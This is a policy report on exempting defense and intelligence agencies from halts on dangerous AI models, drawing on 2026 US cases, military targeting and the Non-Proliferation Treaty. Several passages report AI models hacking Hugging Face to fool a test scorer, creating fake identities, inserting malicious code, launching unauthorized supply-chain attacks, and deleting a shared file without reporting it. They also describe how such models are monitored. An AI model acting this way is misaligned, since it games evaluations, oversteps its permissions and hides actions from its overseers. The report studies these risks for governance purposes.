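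The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* finds that section 2(c) of the memorandum settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what is lawful. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, wants Congress and the courts to decide. She argued in CNAS's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026) that Anthropic overreached by pressing for restrictions beyond the law. The libertarian Cato Institute also wants Congress to decide. Thayer (2026) sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objecting to any vendor of mission-critical AI that reserves control over lawful military uses. Under all three positions, a halt enacted by Congress would have more authority over the Pentagon than one a developer adopted by itself.

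### If a model were halted tomorrow

The effect of an "all lawful uses" clause depends on who halts the model. If the developer pauses it voluntarily, running it is still lawful, so the clause favors the agency. If Congress forbids everyone to run it, the clause no longer helps the agency. The AI Kill Switch Act binds only commercial operators, so an agency with its own copy could still rely on the clause.

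If Anthropic decided that a Claude Gov model was too dangerous to use, it could not switch off a deployed copy, according to the evidence before Lin. If the contract has a term ending the Pentagon's license in that case, Anthropic could claim that the license had ended and ask a court to enforce the term. The D.C. Circuit's reluctance to interfere in April suggests that judges would hesitate, at least in wartime. But that was a preliminary ruling on a procurement decision, and neither court has decided whether a developer can recall a model from a classified network.

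A developer's main leverage is normally its power to withhold the next version, since an old model soon falls behind. A general halt on training would remove most of this leverage, because the Pentagon's copy would remain among the best models available for as long as the halt lasted.

OpenAI could probably do more by changing its filters to block some or all tasks, but its right to do so is less clear. The company claims full discretion over its safety stack and says it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms. The clauses it has published don't include a right to suspend service if the model itself turns out to be dangerous. The Pentagon could cite Memorandum 11 and threaten to end the contract, but doing so would also end the Pentagon's own access.

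The government could also designate a developer that stopped as a supply-chain risk. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the 2018 law covers anyone who manipulates a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. It would therefore seem to cover a developer that disabled a halted model for safety reasons. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A designation may deter a developer from stopping, but it would not secure the model for the agency, because it removes the company's products from government systems.

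The government might be able to use the Defense Production Act to keep access to a halted model. The Act lets the president put defense orders ahead of a company's other business, and an order to keep hosting a model the Pentagon already uses would be fairly close to that. An order to retrain a model or remove its refusals would be harder to defend, because the company would have to make a product it has never sold. All of this is inference, since Hegseth only threatened to use the Act and neither court ruled on whether it could compel access to a model.

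A halt that Congress expressly applied to federal agencies would be much harder to escape. Under settled law, a president cannot override a valid statute by memorandum, and Memorandum 11 requires agencies to follow applicable law when carrying out the memorandum. A president might still claim an independent power as commander in chief to use the model in a war. The rulings on Anthropic do not address that claim.

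The executive branch can already restrict a model without a new statute, as it did in June 2026. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models on June 12, after reports that users could override Fable's safeguards. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to block all foreign nationals from using Fable. Anthropic could not limit access to US citizens, so it disabled the affected models worldwide. On June 26 the government let a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos, and four days later it lifted the controls. Because the controls were aimed at foreign access, they probably gave American agencies no legal reason to stop using either model.

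## How have agencies used models that developers withheld or paused?

The closest real cases to an agency using a halted model come from the United States between April and December 2026, when developers or officials withheld a model or a line of research from the public. In one case, an intelligence agency reportedly used the withheld model for its own work. The others involved early access, testing or supervision of research, and no published evidence shows that agencies used those models or that research in operations.

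### Claude Mythos Preview and the NSA

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to only about 40 organizations because it considered the model's ability to attack computer systems too dangerous for a wider release. It named 12 of them. According to a source in Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, the others included the NSA, the Pentagon agency that leads American eavesdropping and code-breaking. Two sources said that the NSA was using the model, and one said that its use had spread more widely within the Pentagon. At the time, the Pentagon was arguing in court that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk.

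Anthropic imposed the restriction and chose who was exempt from it. It could exempt an intelligence agency without telling the public, which is why the NSA's access came to light through anonymous sources. Anthropic and the Pentagon declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond. The NSA's British counterparts, however, have said they can use Mythos through the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

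It is less clear what the NSA did with the model. Most of the other organizations were scanning their own systems for flaws, and the NSA may have started by doing the same. In June the Financial Times reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to apply Mythos to intelligence work. Small Wars Journal's *NSA Embeds Anthropic Engineers for AI Cyber Ops* (2026), which summarizes the story, adds that nobody has confirmed whether the NSA uses Mythos in offensive missions. If the report is right, the agency wanted to use the model for more than checking its own networks. But "intelligence work" could mean anything from sorting intercepted documents to finding a way into a foreign ministry's email.

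An offensive use would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's rules, since its policy for national security customers already allowed such operations. The terms on which the NSA received Mythos and the engineers' exact tasks are not public. The engineers may have connected the model to the agency's software or fine-tuned it on classified data. Fine-tuning would matter much more under a halt that restricted post-training.

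Small Wars Journal says Anthropic's work with the NSA conflicts with its reason for withholding Mythos. The two are compatible if the company feared misuse by criminals and hostile states but trusted the American government. They are harder to reconcile if the model itself is dangerous, for example because it might act without authorization, since giving its users security clearances would not reduce that risk.

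### Early access under Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which made early government access written policy. Section 3 gives the NSA's director the power to decide which models count as "covered frontier models," based on a classified test of their cyber abilities and after consulting other officials. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners," and may work with the government to choose those partners.

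The order does not say whether agencies may use a model operationally during those 30 days. It makes their access subject to "use" requirements, along with confidentiality and security rules, so a developer could try to limit them to testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the window as time for agencies to probe models for offensive and defensive applications. If a model breaks into a common router during such a test, the NSA has learned a way in that it would want to keep, whatever the purpose of the test.

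Developers may decline to take part, and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, a forum on national security law, a permit system would have needed statutory authority, which the order did not invoke. Ten days later, however, the Commerce Department imposed its export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, Fable 5 was the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 and had been on the market for three days.

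The directive did not stop American agencies from using the models, but Anthropic's worldwide shutdown may have interrupted access for any agency that used them through the company's servers. Published accounts don't establish whether the NSA lost access. It was reportedly using the earlier Mythos Preview, which the quoted part of the directive doesn't name.

On June 26, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. It said it had planned a general release and was limiting the launch at the government's request. The administration approved a broad launch in July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The Center, a progressive think tank, calls the government's program "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done*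 (2026) had reached much the same conclusion in June, citing Fable and GPT-5.6. Both conclusions rely on the inference that OpenAI feared an export-control order, which the company has not said. The inference is reasonable because OpenAI had just seen its main competitor lose a product overnight.

The administration reportedly finalized the program's framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that outsiders still could not tell which models it covered or whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. RUSI, a British defense think tank, contrasts this secrecy with the EU's AI Office, which also has the power to evaluate models, but under a published law.

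In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei writes that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models," but does not name the models or the sources. These would be the closest domestic equivalent to a halted model, but VandeHei does not address whether any agency kept using one after it was rejected.

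### OpenAI's Astra

Astra is the only one of these models whose developer is known to have paused some training because of the model's abilities. OpenAI's safety policy rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. When OpenAI could not rule out this rating for Astra in August 2026, it paused parts of the model's development, the first time it had done so over safety, according to Fortune.

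Astra remained in use during the pause. OpenAI stopped internal activities that did not meet its new security controls. On August 18, it still had to move a significant number of Astra workloads to safer environments and was prioritizing safety research. The two-week stop in reinforcement learning also followed an incident in which other OpenAI models compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face.

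OpenAI said on August 7 that "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organizations would test Astra. It did not name the agencies or say when they would start. A White House official said only that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Neither OpenAI's posts nor the news coverage mentions an agency using Astra for its own operations during the pause, and no public statement rules it out.

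The monitoring that OpenAI required whenever Astra used tools would have made offensive operations awkward. OpenAI says the monitors check for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agency breaking into a foreign network would do everything the monitors are meant to catch, so OpenAI would have had to exempt the agency or let its own employees watch the operation. Such an arrangement could exist secretly on a classified network, but the published rules don't provide for one.

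On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert tests on a well-defended browser, Astra had found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that began when the browser opened a single file. The attack escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In a separate test built from recently disclosed flaws, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. An intelligence agency that found the same flaws might prefer to keep them secret.

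By then OpenAI had restarted its large reinforcement learning run (on August 28) and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release. It planned to offer the model generally but limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, then widen access for defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Astra has since reached the public, and by November a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was in general use. The restriction that remained after the pause therefore applied only to some of the model's abilities.

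OpenAI did not say whether the testers included government agencies. It acknowledged that the limits would block some legitimate defensive work by "agencies and businesses," according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. This suggests that some government users did not get the full version at launch. But the remark may well refer to civilian agencies, and a company would be unlikely to discuss an NSA arrangement at a press briefing.

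### The request to pause cryptography research

The last case concerns research that unreleased models made possible. Much of the encryption that protects the internet depends on mathematical problems that nobody can solve in a practical amount of time. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of that mathematics while testing their models, and they told the government.

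On December 3 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research, except for work by a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says that the request was already some weeks old and that neither the NSA nor the companies had confirmed or denied it by the following day. Three days later a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), added that Google had also paused. One of its two anonymous sources said that Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied.

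The companies responded on December 5 with a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published. The statement mentions neither a request nor a pause. The companies say they consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

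The statement is consistent with the press reports. Safeguards on internal models would limit much of the research that the NSA reportedly wanted stopped, and a small team could still have permission to continue. But the companies also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries, which suggests they may not have been entirely happy with a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more content in a podcast broadcast the next day. He said the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and "who sees what when."

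The legal basis for the request is unclear. Reuters could not establish how the NSA would enforce its wishes, and the Commerce Department has traditionally controlled cryptography exports. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, appealed to commitments the companies had made in a "White House Accord," according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). The companies seem to have acted on a request from an agency they had reason to please, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6.

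If the press reports are accurate, the arrangement is close to an exemption, with a general stop for the companies' researchers and an exception for people who work with an intelligence agency. Reuters reported that the NSA is also considering a right to see significant code-breaking results first, and a rule requiring people in the AI industry to hold security clearances for sensitive work. Some foreign cryptographers could then lose access to their own results.

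The only known use of the findings is defensive. On December 2 the NSA urged organizations to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that do not share the weaknesses. There are no reports that the agency has used the findings to read anyone's messages, but it would be unlikely to disclose this. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public, but VandeHei reports, more worryingly, that the labs believe they could plausibly break encryption with enough computing power.

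Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies will do the same research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." His argument is strong for a theorem, which anyone can rediscover, but weaker for a halted model, because a foreign laboratory can't work out another company's weights from first principles. It would have to steal them or train a comparable model, and an international halt would forbid the training.

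### Is there a habit of privileged access?

| Case | Restriction and its source | Agency access | Confirmed | Only reported or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Anthropic limited the model to about 40 organizations | NSA use; British access through the AI Security Institute | The limited release; British agencies' own statements | NSA use and the embedded engineers reported; offensive use unknown |
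| Executive Order 14409, June | Voluntary early access under a presidential order | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners | The text of the order | The framework's contents and the rejected models |
| Export-control directive, June | The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models | No bar on American agencies | The directive and the shutdown | Whether any agency lost access |
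| Astra, August | OpenAI paused some training and internal work | Testing announced | The pause, the Critical rating and the later release | Operational use during the pause unknown |
| Cryptography, from October | The NSA reportedly asked companies to stop | Findings shared with the government; a small team coordinating with the NSA | The findings, the disclosure to the government and limits on access | The request, the pauses and the team's role |

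The American government regularly sees restricted AI models early. The executive order is the best evidence, because it is written policy and gives the government access before any other outside user. There is much less evidence that agencies also use models denied to others. It consists mainly of the reports about Mythos, which rely on anonymous sources but come from more than one news organization.

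The cases also aren't independent. All of them fall within eight months under one administration, and the Center for American Progress traces the executive order to the announcement of Mythos. They are weak evidence of how another government, or even the next American one, would act.

The need to test these models is also an innocent explanation for much of the early access. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best ones. That is a good reason to involve the NSA, but it means that the government's assessment of a dangerous hacking model depends on an agency whose own work would benefit from the model.

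None of these arrangements was an exemption from an international halt. Such an exemption frees an agency from a promise its government has made to other states, and no government had made one. Anthropic could admit the NSA to its own program, and the White House could write an order in the NSA's favor, without asking China or even Britain. Training had not generally stopped either. Anthropic released Mythos 5 about two months after Mythos Preview. A developer did stop some training in the Astra case, but there is no public evidence of operational use by an agency.

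The agencies' advantage was also temporary. The order allows for a lead of up to 30 days over other trusted partners, and most of Astra's abilities became publicly available within months of the pause. Under an international halt, there would be no general release to end that advantage.

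## Are there good reasons to exempt defense and intelligence agencies?

Under an international halt, an exemption could leave military and intelligence agencies as the only lawful users of a dangerous model for years. Supporters can offer five main arguments for accepting this outcome. Few people have made these arguments about a halt specifically, so they come mostly from wider debates about military AI and about pausing AI development.

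### The model already exists

If a halt is meant to stop developers from building more capable systems, an agency that only runs the halted model does not undermine it. The developer has already paid for the training, and the weights will probably stay on a server anyway. Banning their use would deprive the agency of something valuable without making the next dangerous model less likely. The MIRI draft accepts this reasoning for older models, which it treats as reasonably safe.

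The reasoning is weaker for a model that is dangerous to run. OpenAI faced that problem in July 2026, when its models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. It immediately paused inference in its research clusters for any run of a frontier model that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way of executing code, then decided workload by workload what could resume.

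Inference can also contribute to new models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. An agency that stores many good answers is therefore accumulating training data, even if it doesn't intend to. Each working copy of the weights also gives spies another opportunity to steal them.

### Defenders need it before attackers do

Most large programs contain flaws that nobody has found. If a defender finds one first, it can be repaired, which makes it much less useful to attackers. If governments bar everyone from using a halted model, and a criminal group later steals it or a foreign laboratory trains an equally capable one, networks around the world will still contain flaws that the model could have helped defenders repair. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body of AI developers,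 tells companies to weigh the benefits to defenders because many cyber abilities are useful for both attack and defense. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities partly to balance those benefits against the risk of attacks.

This is probably the best of the five arguments, but it supports access for defenders, most of whom don't work for the military. The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, points out that the flaws Claude can find threaten every software user, not just the government. Hospitals, banks and the volunteers who maintain open-source software have as good a claim to early warning as the Pentagon. An agency protects nobody by keeping a flaw secret for its own attacks, so the argument justifies an exemption only if the agency reports the flaws it finds to the people who can repair them.

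The need may also shrink over time. After a model has searched a program thoroughly, a second search will presumably find fewer flaws, although new code adds new ones.

### States outside the halt will not wait

OpenAI defended its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon partly by arguing that the US military "absolutely needs strong AI models" while potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. OpenAI was writing about ordinary military use, but the argument is stronger under a halt, because a state that did not join the halt could train a better hacking model while the members kept theirs switched off. Anthropic argued similarly about companies when it retreated from a pledge to pause. As summarized in The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, it argued that the world ends up less safe if one lab stops while its rivals race.

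If rivals do keep training, however, permission to run a frozen model won't help for long. Their next model may surpass it within months, and the agency will then need a new one, which will require further training. The argument therefore supports a short halt or no halt at all. It supports an exemption for inference only until rivals catch up.

A halt on one model would also leave agencies with the earlier models, so they would lose the difference in capability between the halted model and the best one they may still use. That difference could be large for breaking into networks and trivial for translating intercepted messages. Someone can believe in strong military AI without supporting access on any terms. OpenAI wrote in the same statement that it remained unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

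### Major powers will not join without an exemption

The Internet Governance Project concludes that a pause in AI development cannot work. It doubts that the United States, China, Russia and other powers would trust one another enough to stop, or would open their advanced hardware and software to foreign inspectors. Each expects a military advantage from leading in AI, so each has an incentive to cheat, and the states that complied could not force a large state to stop cheating.

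Someone who accepts most of this could still want a halt that exempts military uses. If the great powers refuse to give up those uses, negotiators could concede them in exchange for limits on companies. Even with this exemption, a halt that bound every commercial laboratory in the world would keep the model from criminals and slow the commercial race, which a failed negotiation would not.

If governments distrust a halt because a rival might gain a military lead, an exemption that lets the rival's army use the restricted model is unlikely to reassure them and may weaken their commitment to the halt. The exemption also strengthens the objection to inspection, because inspectors would have to examine what the agency did with the model as well as whether it was running.

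No government has publicly made an exemption a condition of joining a halt, so the argument remains a prediction. The Internet Governance Project's pessimism may also stem partly from its view of the danger. It disputes that self-improving AI systems will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI, so it has less reason than most to look for terms that might make a pause work.

### Agencies need it to catch violators

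A secret training run leaves traces, such as chip purchases, electricity use and messages between engineers. Intelligence agencies already collect such information, and a very capable model could search far more of it than human analysts. If a violator finished a dangerous model, defending against it might take a similarly capable one. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most security work, including defense against other models.

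Much of the detection doesn't require the halted model, since older models can compare satellite images or sort shipping records. A model halted for its hacking ability would help most if the agency used it to break into foreign data centers and search them, which the owners would regard as an attack. A joint inspectorate could hold the model instead, though the great powers might not trust the inspectorate with it either.

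A state that can detect violations this way can also control its competitors. Leicht's *Locked Down*, an essay on the American government's growing control of AI, describes how a government could use the most advanced AI to watch anyone trying to catch up, monitor chip production and use, and widen its own lead. An exemption for policing the halt would give its holder the means to do all of this.

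### Why the model was halted

These arguments are mostly about who should hold the halted model, which they treat as a dangerous tool. Security vetting is well suited to that question because it assesses whether people are likely to leak or sell secrets or act for a foreign power. It helps much less if the danger comes from the model itself or from the work it makes possible.

If officials halted a model because it could help criminals attack power grids or terrorists make a pathogen, restricting it to vetted users removes most of the danger. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview followed this logic. The remaining risks are theft of the weights, a disloyal employee, and abuse by the agency, such as spying on citizens. These risks are serious, but governments have long experience with them from other secret technologies.

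OpenAI separates harm by malicious users from harm by a misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers don't intend. It notes that a misaligned model can cause harm during internal development as well as after release.

The Hugging Face incident was a case of this. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had hacked Hugging Face, which hosts a large public collection of AI models and data (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Sam Altman said it had happened while OpenAI was evaluating the models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the models were taking a cybersecurity test and looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. The attack involved no malicious customer or public release, and the people in charge of the models were about as expert as any user could be.

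Government testers have had similar trouble, even as legitimate users with a good reason to run the models. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during its own cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*. The models tried to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most of the activity came from Mythos 5. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* treats the episode as evidence of a growing problem of control.

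An agency could reply that it can contain the model better than a company can. A classified network with no outside connection would have made the attack on Hugging Face much harder. But an agency that wants the model for offensive hacking has to connect it to other people's networks, so it gives up that isolation for the task at which the model is most dangerous. Close monitoring would help, but OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference being monitored, and an agency would also need staff with security clearances who could judge the alarms quickly.

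AI models differ widely in how often they misbehave. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of AI safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Across 25 scenarios and 20 models, the rate ranged from 0.8 percent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Faisal gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

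If these rates held for an agency that assigned 10,000 tasks, it could expect about 80 cases of cheating from the best model and about 6,280 from the worst. However, the rates are a poor guide to military use because the tasks are ordinary ones with no enemy trying to deceive the model, and the score counts cheating without measuring how much damage it could do. The tests also do not cover an agency's fine-tuned copy. The estimates are imprecise as well. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

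A model that scores well on ordinary work may still misbehave when used for hacking. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), an earlier version of the model at the top of Gray Swan's ranking made unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than two older OpenAI models did. The institute simulated every action and switched off the filters that normally block such behavior, so the test measured what the model attempted, not what it would accomplish with the filters on. The later version may behave better. But developers usually correct this kind of fault with further training, which a halt would forbid, so an exempt agency might have to use the model with whatever faults it had when training stopped.

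A developer might halt a model because it can speed up AI research by doing much of the work of building the next one. Anthropic cited this worry in June 2026 when it called for an option to pause. The Internet Governance Project quotes its warning that self-improving AI might raise the "risks of humans losing control over AI systems." Vetting users does not reduce this risk, because a cleared government scientist who uses the model to design a stronger one creates the same danger as an employee of a private laboratory, possibly with less outside scrutiny.

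The purpose of the work matters more than who does it. An agency that used a halted model only to summarize intercepted messages would add little to AI research. But the agency would also have a strong incentive to improve its own AI tools, and outsiders would struggle to distinguish that work from ordinary programming. An exemption would be safe only if it excluded AI research and someone could enforce the exclusion.

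**Precaution based on training size.** A halt can also begin when a training run exceeds a FLOP limit, before anyone has shown that the model can do anything dangerous. Nobody can then say whether limiting access to vetted users would remove the danger, because nobody knows what the danger is. The argument for an exemption on the grounds that the model already exists is strongest here, since the model may turn out to be harmless. The sensible course would be to test the model in isolation and wait for the results before using it in operations. If the tests found a specific danger, such as strong AI research ability, the exemption would be judged as it would be in a halt prompted by that danger.

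| Reason for the halt | Source of the danger | Does a vetted government user remove it? | Main danger that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | The intentions of users | Mostly | Theft, disloyal staff, abuse by the agency |
| Acting against instructions | The model's own behavior | No | Unauthorized actions, above all when the model can reach outside networks |
| Speeding up AI research | The stronger models it could help build | Only if the agency does no AI research with it | Secret development of a successor |
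| Precaution based on training size | Unknown | Unknown until tests are complete | Abilities or faults that the tests miss |

Real halts are likely to combine these reasons. OpenAI worried about both malicious users and misaligned behavior in Astra, so even perfectly trustworthy staff at an agency would have addressed only the first concern. An exemption needs to address every reason that applies.

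### The Minab school strike

Well-meaning military users can also make terrible mistakes with a model that does what they ask. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. GZERO Media reports at least 168 deaths, many of them children, while IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) counts 123 schoolchildren. The US military apparently believed it was hitting a nearby naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps.

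In the war on Iran, the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, an AI-enabled platform from Palantir, to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Maven helped the campaign strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor 2026). The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

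Nobody has shown publicly that Maven or Claude selected the school. The error seems to be much older than the war. According to The Decoder, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital tool that was not linked to the military's official target database. Reviewers later looked at the building several times without updating its entry. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence.

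Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* goes further in clearing the software. Former military leaders told Semafor that the compound would have come from a target list the US had compiled over decades, and that people would have reviewed it again in the day or two before the strike. An unreleased Pentagon review spreads the blame more widely, according to IBTimes UK, citing outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Palantir's system.

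Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, The Next Web reported. Anthropic cannot see prompts on classified networks, so his uncertainty is credible, but the people best able to correct a fault in Claude may therefore never learn whether there was one.

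The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) suggests that AI could have made the bad intelligence deadlier without having created it, because it turned old information into decisions very quickly and left less opportunity to check them. Former officials similarly told O'Connor that the systems largely did what their programmers intended, but that the humans may have been unable to keep up. If that is right, a more capable model could make the problem worse by producing more targets for the same number of reviewers.

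However, GZERO Media observes that people now tend to blame AI when something goes wrong, even without evidence that anyone used it. Claude was also not a halted model, so the Minab strike is weak evidence of how one would perform. It is better evidence about secrecy, because the Pentagon still had not published its findings by late November, almost nine months after the strike. If an exempt agency made a comparable mistake with a halted model, other governments and the public might be unable to find out whether the model had failed, and therefore to judge whether the exemption should continue.

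### Power inside the state

Secrecy also affects the balance of power within a country. Leicht accepts that advanced AI poses real security risks and expects governments to take control of it regardless of what anyone writes. He fears that control will end up with the intelligence agencies. Once they classify the important information, outsiders can no longer audit their decisions, and the agencies can argue that only they know enough to make the next one. He thinks this can happen without a plot, because at each step officials respond to a genuine risk and most people are relieved that somebody is acting.

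A halt that exempted these agencies would strengthen this tendency by stopping everyone else from catching up. A model that can break into well-defended networks might let a commander read the email of the legislators who oversee the army. Many governments have stayed democratic while keeping a monopoly on tanks and missiles, but those weapons don't give commanders that ability.

The Internet Governance Project cites the history of encryption as a warning. In the 1970s the US government classified the technology as a weapon, then tried for decades to keep strong encryption from civilians to preserve its own ability to spy. Leicht counts this among the few cases in which a modern state failed to control a technology, because encryption was too elusive. Frontier AI depends on large data centers and scarce chips, which are much easier to find and seize, so a government that tried to keep it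 from civilians might succeed.

Leicht would divide the power by keeping civilian agencies involved, having Congress pass a law soon, protecting whistleblowers and building up independent evaluators who understand the models better than the NSA does. For a halted model, that would mean giving some people outside the agency access to it. Each of them would make abuse by the agency harder to hide, but could also leak the weights.

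## What does the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty show about exempting some states?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons but lets five of them keep theirs. It has been in force since 1970, so its exemption has a long record, unlike any AI carve-out. Nearly every state has accepted the unequal terms, and few have built nuclear weapons since. Many states without nuclear weapons still resent the terms. An AI carve-out would also differ from the treaty in ways that make the treaty's record a limited guide.

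### The bargain

Article IX of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by UNODA, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China had all done so by 1964. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five nuclear-weapon states by leaving them out of its ban on acquiring nuclear weapons. In Article II, only the other members promise not to receive or make such weapons. In Article I, the five promise not to transfer them to anyone or help non-nuclear-weapon states get them. No article gives the five permission to own nuclear weapons, but none forbids them from keeping, improving or adding to their own arsenals.

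Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material in peaceful use doesn't end up in weapons. In return, Article IV recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and promises them the fullest possible exchange of equipment and know-how. Under Article V, the five nuclear-weapon states also promised to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions without charging for their research costs. Some engineers then hoped to use such explosions to dig canals, but the five never shared any such benefits.

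Article VI commits all members to negotiate "in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and appoints no one to judge whether the five nuclear-weapon states are complying.

The exemption is very hard to change. An amendment needs the consent of all five nuclear-weapon states, so each can veto any change to its own privileges. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of members could extend it for a limited period or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear-weapon states lost the chance to make a later renewal depend on progress toward disarmament.

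The cutoff date also permanently excludes latecomers from the exemption. India exploded its first nuclear device in 1974 and could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons. An AI treaty that exempted whichever states held a frontier model on a certain day would create the same problem for a country that finished its first such model a month later.

### Voluntary inspections in the weapon states

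By late 1967 the one-sided inspections had become a serious obstacle to the treaty. Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community feared that inspectors would disrupt their civilian nuclear plants and learn industrial secrets, while competitors in the weapon states would face no inspections. President Lyndon Johnson responded on December 2 by offering to open all American nuclear activities to the IAEA except those "with direct national security significance." Britain made a similar offer two days later. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation's *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, a State Department history published with the agreement's text, credits the two offers with winning over key industrial countries.

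Under the agreement that followed, the United States lists the facilities it considers eligible, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The United States can remove a facility from the list if the facility takes on national security work, and can move nuclear material from an inspected site to an uninspected one. A later British agreement, published by the UK government (2018), similarly allows deletions at any time "for national security reasons."

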